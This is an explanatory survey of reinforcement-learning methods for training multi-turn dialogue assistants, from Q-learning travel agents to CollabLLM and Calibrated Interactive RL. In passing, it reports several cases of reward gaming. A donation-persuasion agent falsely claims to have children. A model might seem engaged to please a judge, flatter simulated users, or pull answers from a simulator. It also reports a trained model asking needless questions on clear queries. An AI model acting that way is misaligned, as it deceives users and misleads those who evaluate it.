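$$0.3 \times 0.8 \times (0.50 - V) = 0.7 \times 0.2 \times (V - 0.25),$$

which gives $V \approx 0.41$.

$Q$ averages over the user's possible responses, which the agent can't choose, while $V$ is weighted towards the best of the agent's own options. If $Q$ were also weighted towards the best outcomes, the method would overrate replies that led to good results only by luck.

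Snell and colleagues add two more safeguards. They train two estimates of $Q$ and use the lower one, and they include a loss term that lowers the values of tokens that did not occur in the data. Hong and colleagues set the weight of this loss term to zero, so they relied more on the other safeguards.

The learned values do not replace the language model. They adjust its probabilities as it writes:

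$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}.$$

Suppose the base model has learned from the data to guess 70% of the time. If each reply counts as a single action, setting $\beta = 8$ makes the agent ask 76% of the time. The base model is another safeguard, because a token it would almost never write stays unlikely unless its estimated value is enormous. A developer can change $\beta$ without retraining.

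### Joining parts of different conversations

Q-learning can find a strategy that no conversation in the data contains, by joining the start of one to the end of another. Researchers call this *trajectory stitching*. Suppose the data consist of three invented dialogues:

| Agent's opening | Customer's response | Recommendation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short question about budget | Says money is tight | Luxury tour | 0 |
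| A long questionnaire | Says money is tight | Street market | 1 |
| A long questionnaire | Leaves | None | 0 |

The best strategy is to ask the short question and then recommend the market. A model that imitates only successful dialogues learns both to give the questionnaire and to recommend the market. A method that scores each opening by its average result also ranks the questionnaire, at 0.5, above the short question, at 0.

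Implicit Q-learning starts from the later choice. Once the customer has said that money is tight, one recommendation is worth 0 and the other is worth 1, so with $\tau = 0.8$ the state is worth 0.8. If we ignore the discount, the short question is also worth 0.8 because it always leads to that state, and the questionnaire is worth 0.4 because it leads there half the time. The policy therefore opens with the question from the first dialogue and recommends the market from the second.

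In a real dataset, the two moments when the customer mentions money would be different states, because the state is the full text of the conversation. Stitching works only if the network treats them as similar. The data must also contain the useful pieces, and Snell and colleagues warn that their method may fail when the data are very poor.

Experiments by Snell and colleagues suggest that Q-learning is worth the added complexity when the training dialogues are not already close to optimal. An agent asked a simulated partner questions about a hidden image and lost a point for every turn in which the image could not yet be identified from the dialogue. The human dialogues in the training data were already close to optimal for this task, and Q-learning scored $-5.21$, against $-5.07$ for imitating the best dialogues. The researchers then also took off two points whenever the partner answered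 yes or no, which made many of the recorded questions bad choices. Q-learning now scored $-5.57$, against $-7.48$ for imitating the best dialogues and $-10.85$ for imitating all of them.

### Tests with 12 people and 50 simulated customers

Hong and colleagues trained GPT-2, a far smaller and older model than GPT-3.5, on the imagined dialogues. Training took less than three days on a single graphics processor. They compared the trained model with GPT-3.5, which they gave a description of the task and an instruction to gather information about the user. Twelve people spoke to each agent three times per task, in random order and without knowing which was which, then rated it from 1 to 5.

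| Average rating | Tutor, prompted GPT-3.5 | Tutor, trained GPT-2 | Travel agent, prompted GPT-3.5 | Travel agent, trained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accomplished the task | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Natural conversation | 2.3 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Asked useful questions | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Overall satisfaction | 2.4 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The transcripts suggest why people preferred the trained agents. When a newcomer asked about behaviour cloning, GPT-3.5 replied with a numbered questionnaire. The trained tutor asked whether the person had heard of artificial intelligence, then whether they had ever used a computer, and based its explanation on the answers. Prompting GPT-3.5 to give short replies and ask one question at a time might have closed part of the gap. The ratings also don't measure how much anyone learned, because the pupils didn't take a test.

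Hong and colleagues also tested the travel agents on 50 simulated customers, played by GPT-3.5. Each customer had a personality and one activity they would enjoy, and the agent succeeded if it recommended that activity within 15 messages, counting messages from both sides.

| | Prompted GPT-3.5 | Trained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| First recommendation correct | 18% | 44% |
| Correct recommendation eventually | 82% | 86% |
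| Average tokens per reply | 118 | 43 |

The difference in eventual success was two customers out of 50. The trained agent's main advantage was finding the right activity sooner and with less text. Hong and colleagues note that the simulated customers made the task too easy because they often said plainly what they liked, while a real person who was unsure would give vaguer answers. GPT-3.5 had also written the training dialogues, so the trained agent was tested on customers much like those it had practised on.

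The comparison between reinforcement learning and imitation has a different weakness, because Hong and colleagues looked for difficult conversations, expecting the two methods to perform similarly in ordinary ones. They played the users themselves, pretending to overestimate their knowledge or objecting to a recommendation, and the 12 participants rated the resulting dialogues. Satisfaction with the tutor averaged 3.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.8 for imitation, compared with 3.4 and 1.9 for the travel agent. Imitating only the successful dialogues did slightly worse than imitating all of them.

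In one of these dialogues, the agent has recommended a luxury shopping tour and the customer, played by a researcher, worries about the cost. Both imitation agents promise to respect the budget but suggest nothing, while the reinforcement learning agent proposes street markets and street food. Stitching should make this kind of recovery possible, although Wang, Yuan and colleagues argue that agents cannot learn it reliably from fixed data. But the published dialogues with the imitation agents stop at their unhelpful replies, while the one with the reinforcement learning agent continues until the customer says that the idea sounds perfect. The raters were therefore judging the researchers' reactions as well as the agents' words. The dialogues show that the agent can recover in a few chosen cases, but they don't show how often it would do so with real customers.

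### Rewriting real dialogues in hindsight

*Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, a later paper by the same group (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024), found that agents trained on conversations written from scratch lacked some strategies, including how to recover from a user's negative reaction. The group studied persuading someone to donate to charity and comforting someone in distress, tasks at which even people rarely succeed. GPT-3.5 can't write many convincing examples of an agent persuading a sceptical donor if it lacks a strategy for doing so.

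Their solution started with about 1,000 real dialogues for each task. GPT-3.5 read each dialogue after it was complete, because mistakes are easier to spot once you have seen how the other person reacted, and suggested better replies for the agent at three points. A second model then continued the conversation from one of these replies. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned this model on the human dialogues because many ordinary language models made the users too agreeable and too formal. To simulate more difficult users, they generated some continuations with a version trained only on the least successful quarter of the dialogues. GPT-3.5 scored the new endings, using real scored dialogues as examples. The rewritten conversations expanded the dataset to five times its original size, and the researchers then used implicit language Q-learning to train a model with 7 billion parameters.

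Fifteen people tested the agents on each task. The persuasion score depended on how much of $2 the person agreed to donate. The counselling score was the fall in negative emotion that people reported on a five-point scale.

| Average score | Prompted GPT-3.5 | Trained on dialogues written from scratch | Trained on rewritten dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations, simulated people | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
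| Donations, real people | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Fall in negative emotion, real people | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

With simulated donors, rewriting more than doubled the score of the best prompt. With real donors, the advantage shrank to 0.06, less than the standard error of the agent's average score, which would be about 0.11 even if all 15 people spoke to the agent three times. Hong and colleagues attribute the larger gain in simulation to the simulated users, half of whom were prompted to be unfriendly or sceptical. The counselling result is stronger evidence for rewriting. With real people, the 2023 method (middle column) did no better than prompting in counselling and only 0.01 better in donations.

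The persuasion agent also had an incentive to lie, because its reward depended only on donations. Training would reinforce any claim that raised money, whether or not it was true. In one published conversation, the agent tells a reluctant parent that it has children of its own and that it hurts to see them suffer.

### Whether training still beats prompting

GPT-3.5 was a weak baseline by later standards, but the 2023 method, implicit language Q-learning, did not always beat it. In *Q-SFT*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) trained GPT-2 on 100,000 games of Twenty Questions in which GPT-3.5 had played both sides. The agent lost a point for each question that failed to name the hidden object. Implicit language Q-learning averaged $-14.2$, better than imitation at $-17.3$ but worse than prompted GPT-3.5 at $-13.2$.

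Hong and colleagues suggest that Q-learning wastes some of what a language model has learned. The model can already predict probabilities, but Q-learning adds a new, untrained output layer to predict values, and the targets for those values keep changing during training. Their alternative weights each token in ordinary supervised training by its expected return, so that the existing probabilities serve as cautious value estimates. This method scored $-13.1$, level with GPT-3.5, and benefited more than the older method from using larger versions of GPT-2.

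Against GPT-4, the small trained models fell clearly behind. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025), in *Planning without Search*, returned to the charity task with simulated, sceptical donors:

| Agent | Average donation |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, offline reinforcement learning | $0.31 |
| GPT-2, further interactive training | $0.36 |
| Prompted GPT-4 | $0.54 |
| GPT-4, searching over 30 simulated continuations | $0.78 |
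| GPT-4, guided by a small value network | $0.87 |

The GPT-2 agents used a different algorithm from the 2023 paper, and their replies were often nonsensical or off topic. Reinforcement learning helped when it guided GPT-4, the stronger model, instead of replacing it. Hong and colleagues could not retrain GPT-4 because its developer did not offer the necessary access. They trained a small network on 2,500 simulated dialogues to estimate how likely a strategy is to lead to a particular outcome. GPT-4 proposes a strategy, a language model describes two good outcomes and two bad ones, and the network estimates the probability of each. GPT-4 then uses these estimates to revise its strategy.

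In one example, GPT-4 planned to describe the charity's achievements to a sceptical donor. The network estimated an 11% chance that this would interest the donor and a 58% chance that the donor would remain unconvinced, so GPT-4 switched to offering evidence of how the charity spends its money. When Hong and colleagues replaced these descriptions of outcomes with a single number for the chance of success, the average donation fell to $0.53, about the same as with prompting alone.

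In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced the group's fixed, imagined data with new interactions, sometimes combined with replayed earlier ones. They trained open models this way and compared them with prompted GPT-5. A critic predicts in words how the conversation will turn out, and the model learns to produce the reply it would have written after reading that criticism. On customer service tasks for an online shop, a trained model with 32 billion parameters succeeded 56 to 58% of the time, against 44% for GPT-5. On airline bookings, which were not in its training data, it succeeded 41 to 43% of the time, against 32%. In Twenty Questions the two were close, at 31 to 32% and 30%. A version with 7 billion parameters trailed GPT-5 on all three. GPT-5 also played the customers and answered the questions, so these results do not show whether the 32-billion-parameter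 model would keep its advantage with real people.

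## CollabLLM and practice against a simulated user

Success is harder to define when someone wants help writing an article than when the goal is a donation or a correct guess, because the person often can't say at the start what they want. Wu and colleagues designed CollabLLM, a method for training assistants, for such requests. For each candidate reply, it continues the conversation several times with a simulated user and scores the reply by how those conversations go.

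### Scoring a reply by what it leads to

Suppose the conversation so far is $h$ and the user's goal is $g$. The score of a reply $m$, which Wu and colleagues call its *multiturn-aware reward*, is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big],$$

where $f$ stands for the turns that follow and $R^*$ scores the whole conversation. This is essentially a Q-function, but CollabLLM estimates it by playing the conversation forward, without training a network to predict it. Playing every conversation to its end would cost too much, so the method looks ahead at most two exchanges and averages three such continuations.

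The score of each continuation has three parts:

$$R^*(t \mid g) \approx S(t, g) - \min\big[\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}(t),\, 1\big] + J(t).$$

$S$ measures task success by comparing the latest article, program or answer with a reference version. The middle term is a penalty for the text that the user has to read and write. For articles, $\lambda = 0.0001$, so 1,000 tokens lower the reward by 0.1. For code and mathematics, $\lambda$ is five times as large. $J$ is a model judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how interactive the assistant was.

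In CollabLLM, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. Its prompt includes instructions to start vaguely, put in little effort and make occasional mistakes. The prompt also contains the finished article that the user supposedly wants, so the simulated user can compare a draft with the finished version, which few real writers can do.

Suppose a user asks for an article about optimism and well-being. The assistant could write a full draft at once, or first ask about tone and emphasis. With invented numbers, the six continuations might look like this:

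| Reply | Similarity to the goal article | Tokens | Interactivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.30 | 2,400 | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| Draft | 0.34 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Draft | 0.32 | 2,800 | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| Question | 0.40 | 1,500 | 0.8 | 1.05 |
| Question | 0.36 | 1,700 | 0.7 | 0.89 |
| Question | 0.20 | 1,900 | 0.6 | 0.61 |

The draft averages 0.48 and the question 0.85. In the last row, the simulated user gives an unhelpful answer and the article turns out badly, but averaging limits the effect of one unlucky conversation. Most of the gap comes from the judge's ratings, without which the averages would be 0.08 and 0.15.

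Wu and colleagues use a real training example to show the effect of looking ahead. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code immediately, but the code also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, which the user never requested. The other reply asks which options the user wants. A judge that sees only the reply rates the code higher, since it looks more complete. Both replies score zero on a test of correctness, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. The question scores clearly higher when the method simulates the next two exchanges, because by then the user has answered and the assistant has written the right program.

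### From scores to training

For the initial training data, GPT-4o wrote several candidate replies at each turn. CollabLLM ranked them, kept the best one and continued the conversation from there, which produced 500 conversations for each of three tasks. Wu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, in several ways:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates the highest-scoring replies.
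- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same conversation. It makes the higher-scoring reply more likely relative to the lower-scoring one, without a separate reward model.
- In interactive training, the model writes its own candidates and the simulation scores them. Wu and colleagues fed these scores either to DPO or to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method.

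The offline scores reflect how the conversation turns out after a question when GPT-4o handles the user's answer. A smaller model may use the same answer less well, and only interactive training accounts for this.

### Tests with simulated users

The tests used 100 published articles, 600 programming problems and 200 hard mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user again. Wu and colleagues compared the trained models with the original Llama and with a version prompted to be proactive and ask clarifying questions.

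| | Original | Prompted | Trained, PPO | Trained, interactive DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles: similarity to the goal (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 38.5 | 36.8 |
| Articles: tokens per conversation | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Articles: interactivity, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 78 | 92 |
| Code: tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 13.0% | 16.5% |

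Wu and colleagues report that the interactive DPO model achieved an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the better baseline. In mathematics, it solved eight more problems out of 200 than prompting did, a difference that could be due to chance.

Interactivity improved far more, but the training reward included a judge's rating of it. The test judge was a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was told to give the top mark only to assistants that ask all the relevant questions. On the scale of the training reward, the interactive DPO model's advantage over prompting in article writing is about 0.02 for similarity, 0.02 for brevity and 0.30 for interactivity. If the training judge marked the same way, the model could raise its reward much more by seeming engaged than by producing a better article.

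Training on programming also made the model ask more clarifying questions in a different task. Wu and colleagues gave it a set of questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also asked many more unnecessary questions, answering only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%.

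### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each participant chose a topic, made some notes and worked with a randomly assigned assistant: the original Llama, the prompted version or a CollabLLM model. Participants had to complete at least eight exchanges and rated the conversation from 1 to 10 after every three. At the end, they rated the document and the whole interaction.

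The paper's abstract reports a 17.6% increase in satisfaction. This appears to be a percentage-point difference in document ratings, since 56.9% of CollabLLM users gave their document one of the highest ratings, compared with 39.3% of people using the original model. The average ratings differed much less. In a blog post for Microsoft, Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM scored 0.12 points higher than the best baseline for document quality and 0.14 higher for the interaction. CollabLLM users also finished 129 seconds sooner, a 10.4% reduction on a task of about 21 minutes, and took 15.6% less time than users of the prompted version.

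The published percentages are consistent with groups of about 60 people per assistant, which would make the gap in top ratings borderline significant statistically. The difference of 0.12 in the average could easily be due to chance. The evidence on engagement is stronger, as 63.8% found the CollabLLM model highly engaging, against 42.6% for the original. Ratings of the original model also fell between the sixth and ninth exchanges, while those of the other two assistants rose.

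Participants' comments help explain the ratings. One complained that the original model agreed with nearly everything, and another said the prompted version kept asking the same questions. On the project's website, Wu and colleagues quote someone who expected a quick summary, got questions instead, and felt there was less editing to do afterwards. But the trained model also sometimes asked people for information they had already given.

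The study supports the claim that a model can learn useful conversational habits from a simulated user and keep them with real people, at least on writing tasks. It doesn't show that looking ahead caused the improvement, because no group used a Llama model trained on the same kind of GPT-4o data with each reply scored on its own. Some of the benefit may have come from imitating a stronger model. Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of scoring only in simulation, where looking ahead did better.

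The participants judged their own documents, without any check by independent readers. They were also paid $10 to complete at least eight exchanges, whereas an ordinary user who dislikes being questioned can leave. A later test with people, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), found no clear benefit from training with role-playing simulators, the kind CollabLLM uses.

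### Other ways to assign credit across turns

Working out which turns deserve credit for the outcome of a conversation is called *credit assignment*. CollabLLM does this by simulating three continuations of the conversation from each candidate reply, each up to two exchanges long. Scoring two candidates at each of five turns can therefore take 60 extra exchanges with the simulated user.

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, need only one extra continuation per training example. Their method, REFUEL, has the current policy $\pi_t$ hold a conversation with a simulated user. It then returns to a random turn, writes a different reply and plays the rest of the conversation again. A reward model scores both conversations. Training adjusts the new policy $\pi$ to make the two sides of this equation as close as possible, where $y$ and $y'$ are the two replies and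 $s$ is their shared history:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s)}\right) = r(\text{conversation with } y) - r(\text{conversation with } y').$$

If the conversation with the clarifying question scores 0.3 higher than the one with the draft, and the step size $\eta$ is 1, the update pushes the odds of asking toward $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35, times their previous value. The reward difference from a single pair of conversations is noisy but correct on average, so REFUEL works without a critic. The policy also trains on its own conversations, including its earlier mistakes. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each trained model with the original Llama-3-8B on 500 prompts. At the fifth turn, REFUEL won 59.4% of comparisons after one round of training. A similar method trained only on the last turns of recorded conversations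 won 42.2%. Training on the last turn of the policy's own conversations won 57.8%, too close to REFUEL's result to tell the two apart. The tests therefore support training on the policy's own conversations more clearly than they support scoring every turn by what follows it.

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, learn directly from choices between two complete conversations, without the usual reward-model assumption that every conversation has a quality score and that people prefer the higher one. Like Zhang and colleagues, they argue that raters need to see what follows a question before judging it. Their algorithm defines the value of a reply as the probability that the resulting conversation will beat another one by the current policy, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The opponent therefore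 improves along with the policy. In theory, training converges to a policy that no alternative would beat more than half the time, once the penalty is taken into account. Shani and colleagues tested the method on conversations between a simulated teacher and pupil, using models with 3 billion parameters and Google's Gemini Ultra as the judge. Gemini Ultra preferred their method to conventional RLHF trained on whole conversations 86% of the time, and to RLHF trained on single turns more than 90% of the time. It had also supplied the training preferences, so these figures show how well the method learned Gemini Ultra's preferences about teaching. In another comparison, relevant to CollabLLM's offline data, they scored each reply by how the conversation would probably continue, but only once and with the initial policy. This did worse than training on whole conversations, and they point out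 that such estimates become biased as the policy changes.

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) divides the problem into two levels. A critic learns the value of complete replies, so a reward at the end of a six-turn conversation has to travel back only six steps, even if the replies contain hundreds of tokens. The critic's Q-function uses the loss from implicit language Q-learning, but with whole replies as actions instead of tokens. A second algorithm then trains the language model token by token, using the critic's estimate of the reply's advantage as the reward. The critic can reuse old conversations, which PPO discards after each update. In Twenty Questions, ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 games to reach an average score that took PPO more than 100,000. On one of the paper's tasks, the token-level implicit Q-learning that Hong and colleagues used for their travel agent took more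 than ten days to converge. The experiments used text games and a shopping site, mostly with GPT-2, and had no human users. But reusing conversations would matter most with human users, because each new conversation takes up someone's time.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, tested whether dividing credit among turns is worth the trouble. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on five tasks with simulated users, including travel planning and persuasion, and tested them on these and three others. Giving each turn only the reward it earned directly made training collapse, because most turns earned nothing, including useful questions. All the successful versions used GRPO, which needs one score per conversation. Qian and colleagues compared a plain sum of the turn rewards with a discounted sum,

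$$R_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad R_{\text{discounted}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a success on the second turn is worth 0.90 and one on the sixth is worth 0.59, while the plain sum gives both 1. Discounting therefore lets GRPO learn from a group even when every conversation in it succeeds. When every turn in a conversation received equal credit, switching from the plain to the discounted sum raised the larger model's average score from 0.508 to 0.565. Two more elaborate ways of dividing credit scored lower, at 0.534 and 0.554. Qian and colleagues attribute this to their rules for assigning credit, which could not distinguish an insightful question from an irrelevant one when neither earned an immediate reward.

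Qian and colleagues also tested their best models with people in two guessing games. In one, the larger model succeeded 56% of the time with simulated users and 78% of the time with real ones. The real users gave helpful hints, while GPT-4o, the simulated user, answered little more than yes or no. An assistant can therefore do better with real users than with simulated ones when people are keen to cooperate. But they didn't test an untrained model with people, so the result doesn't show how much the training helped.

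Several methods use the simulated user's reactions to try to assign credit to each turn more accurately. *EIBench* (2026) trains assistants to comfort upset users and rewards each turn that leaves the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) combines the user's next reaction with a reward for completing the task. Because that reaction already occurs in the training conversation, the method needs no extra continuations or critic. In *MIMESIS* (2026), a trained simulator also produces the user's private thoughts, which the method turns into coaching notes on individual replies. The assistant learns from the notes during training but doesn't see them while talking to the user.

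These methods avoid much of CollabLLM's extra simulation, and they can distinguish good turns from bad ones within a conversation. They also give the simulator more influence over what the assistant learns. If a simulated user responds favorably to compliments, for example, flattery can earn a reward on every turn, even when the final task reward is accurate.

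## How small errors grow over a conversation in Calibrated Interactive RL

The more an assistant learns from a simulated user's reactions, the more it matters whether real people would react the same way. Wang and colleagues at Fudan University tried to work out how much such differences can harm an assistant's performance over a whole conversation. In May 2026 they published two mathematical bounds, one for assistants trained on fixed histories and one for assistants trained with an inaccurate simulator. They also proposed a training method, Calibrated Interactive RL, to reduce both kinds of error.

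### Deriving the two bounds

Training on fixed histories scores only the policy's next reply to a recorded conversation, whereas in use the earlier turns are the policy's own.

The first bound compares the trained policy $\pi$ with the policy $\pi'$ that produced the recordings, over a conversation of $H$ turns numbered from 0. The error $\varepsilon_i$ measures how differently the two policies reply to the same recorded history at turn $i$. It adds up the differences in probability over all possible replies, so it is 0 if the policies behave identically and 2 if they never give the same reply. $\Delta_t$ is the same kind of distance between the histories that the two policies have reached by turn $t$. The proof has four steps:

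1. Both conversations start in the same way, so $\Delta_0 = 0$.
2. A different reply can lead to a different history. The user's response adds nothing to the distance, because both policies face the same user. Therefore $\Delta_{t+1} \le \Delta_t + \varepsilon_t$, which means that $\Delta_t$ is at most the sum of all the earlier errors.
3. The reward at turn $t$ depends on the history and the reply. If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$, the average reward at that turn can differ by at most $R_{\max}(\Delta_t + \varepsilon_t)$.
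4. Adding up the turns counts the error at turn 0 $H$ times, the error at turn 1 $H-1$ times, and so on.

With $J$ for the average total reward, this gives

$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi')| \le R_{\max}\big[H\varepsilon_0 + (H-1)\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_{H-1}\big].$$

The second bound keeps the policy fixed and changes the user. Here $\delta_i$ is the distance between a real user's possible responses at turn $i$ and the simulator's, averaged over conversations with real users. The histories drift apart in the same way, so

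$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \le R_{\max}\big[H\delta_0 + (H-1)\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_{H-1}\big].$$

Suppose each turn earns a reward between 0 and 1, so $R_{\max} = 1$, and the error is 0.05 at every turn. For a five-turn conversation, either bound is $0.05 \times (5+4+3+2+1) = 0.75$ out of a possible 5. For ten turns, it is 2.75 out of 10. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the bound and raises it from 15% to 27.5% of the possible reward.

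### How fast real errors grow

These are upper bounds, so they limit how large the damage can be but don't show that any occurs. How close a real conversation comes to the limit depends largely on whether mistakes have lasting effects.

In an example adapted from Lobel and Parr (2024), *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, an assistant earns 1 for every turn in which the customer is present. The real customer always stays, but the simulated one has a 2.5% chance of leaving for good after each turn, which makes $\delta = 0.05$. The simulation then underestimates the total reward by 0.24 over five turns and 1.05 over ten. Lobel and Parr prove that a simulator error of this size cannot cause a larger underestimate when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bounds of 0.75 and 2.75 are about two and a half to three times too high. If the simulated customer only missed single turns,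 with the same 2.5% chance each time, the underestimate would grow roughly in line with the length of the conversation, from 0.10 over five turns to about 0.23 over ten.

The idea of quadratic growth comes from older work on imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a program that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in situations the expert meets. Over $T$ steps, it can make as many as $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes, because one mistake may put it in a situation the expert never met. With a 1% error rate and ten steps, that is up to one mistake, instead of the 0.1 we would expect if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes. Errors do grow this fast in some problems.

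Ross and colleagues also show when small errors don't compound. If the expert could take over after any single mistake and limit the resulting loss to $u$, a policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself would lose at most $uT\varepsilon$ over $T$ steps. In their algorithm, DAgger, the policy acts, the expert says what it should have done at each point, and the policy is retrained on the answers. Interactive training also exposes the policy to its own mistakes, but it uses a reward instead of the expert's advice. Gao and colleagues applied the same reasoning to dialogue in 2024.

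Quadratic growth also requires the total reward at stake to grow with the conversation. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out that the classical bound for imitation is linear in length when the total reward has a fixed range. They prove that imitation from fixed data can sometimes avoid even linear growth, provided, among other conditions, that the model can represent the expert exactly. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the only reward comes at the end, so Step 3 of their proof applies to a single turn and the bound becomes $R_{\max}\sum_i \varepsilon_i$. With an error of 0.05 per turn, the bound is 0.25 out of a possible 1 for five turns and 0.50 for ten, which is still a large potential loss but grows linearly.

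The first bound has a more basic limitation as an argument against fixed histories, because it covers any difference between the two policies, including an improvement. Reinforcement learning is supposed to move the policy away from the behaviour in the recordings, so a large $\varepsilon$ may mean training has worked.

The second bound applies to a single policy, but training keeps changing the policy and favours behaviour that the simulator overrates. A simulator that is accurate for the initial policy may be much less accurate for the final one. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes fitting a simulator against the policy that would expose its worst errors. Its experiments use continuous control tasks, not language. Language also makes $\delta$ hard to interpret, because the distance treats "shorter, please" and "can you cut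 this down?" as entirely different responses. Wang and colleagues do not estimate $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$ for their own models.

### Fitting the simulator and training the policy

Calibrated Interactive RL has two phases. In the first, a language model learns to play the user by predicting the user's turns in reference conversations. The simulator sees the original request $x$, the correct solution $y^*$, the history $h_t$ and the assistant's latest reply $a_t$, and training minimises

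$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_{\text{sim}}(u_t \mid x, y^*, h_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $u_t$ is what the user wrote next. Access to the solution lets the simulator recognise a wrong answer and object to it. In the second phase, the researchers freeze the simulator and use GRPO to train the policy on groups of 32 conversations with it, scored only on the final result.

Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B as the simulator and the smaller Gemma-3-4B as the policy. They adapted two of CollabLLM's tasks, editing an article and solving hard mathematics problems. The reward for editing is the BLEU score against the finished article. The reward for mathematics is 1 if a model judge finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. Conversations last up to seven exchanges. They removed the penalty for moving away from a reference model and relied on clipping to keep training stable.

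There were 1,860 reference conversations for mathematics and 16,028 for editing. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, wrote the user's side instead of a person, in conversation with the untrained Gemma.

### Results in mathematics and editing

The test used 200 problems per task. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over three runs.

| Training | Mathematics: correct | Editing: BLEU | Editing: tokens per conversation |
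|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 2,470 |
| CollabLLM, offline DPO | 82.3% ± 1.9 | 33.1 ± 0.4 | 2,380 |
| Fixed histories | 85.0% ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 3,090 |
| Interactive, prompted simulator | 89.3% ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 4,000 |
| Interactive, calibrated simulator | 91.5% ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 2,270 |

In mathematics, the calibrated version solved about 13 more problems than the version trained on fixed histories, a difference well outside the spread. Its lead over the prompted simulator was only about four problems, and its lead over fixed histories in editing was 0.8 BLEU, both within the spread. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows, because the paper's checklist describes the three runs as repeated evaluations to allow for randomness in the replies, and training the same model again could give a different result.

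The editing results contradict Wang and colleagues' conclusion that interactive training consistently beats training on fixed histories. In editing, interactive training with the prompted simulator left the model 6 points worse than no training at all and made its conversations over 60% longer. Averaged over the two tasks, this method scored 57.7, compared with 59.4 for fixed histories. Interactive training was useful in editing only with a suitable simulator. Replacing the prompted simulator with the calibrated one raised the editing score by 8.5 points, compared with 2.2 in mathematics.

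Calibrated Interactive RL attributes the problem to the prompted simulator, which accepts bad work and reveals the answer too early. Acceptance alone can't earn a reward, since BLEU compares the final document with the reference article whether or not the user liked it. Revealing the answer seems a more likely explanation. The simulator has the finished article in its prompt, so a policy could learn to extract the text from the user instead of learning to write. That skill would be useless with a user who reveals less. The paper includes no experiment that separates these explanations.

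The CollabLLM reproduction barely improved the base model, Gemma, adding 0.9 BLEU in editing and nothing in mathematics. In the original experiments, offline DPO raised Llama-3.1-8B from 32.2 to 36.4 BLEU and from 11.0% to 15.5% in mathematics. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak result to the lack of interaction during training. But offline training accounted for most of CollabLLM's original gains, and interactive DPO added only 0.4 BLEU and one percentage point in mathematics. The choice of model may matter more, because Gemma could already solve most of the mathematics problems. The researchers reproduced only the offline version, so their comparison doesn't show how well CollabLLM's interactive training would work on Gemma.

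### Calibrated to another language model

Qwen3-235B also played the user in the tests and judged the mathematics answers in both training and testing. Wang and colleagues trained their simulator to imitate this test user, although they describe the evaluation as independent of the simulator used in training. The policy trained on fixed histories had a similar advantage, because those histories also came from conversations with Qwen3-235B. Of the three training conditions, only the prompted simulator used no data from the test user, and it was the one that failed at editing.

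If we treat Qwen3-235B as a stand-in for the people an assistant will serve, the experiment suggests that fitting a simulator to the intended users can prevent a serious loss of quality. However, a large language model playing a user may be polite, consistent and articulate in ways that people are not, and a simulator that copies it will have the same traits. No people took part in the study, so we can't tell from it whether the calibrated simulator was any closer to human behaviour than the prompted one. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* tested the same idea with real participants.

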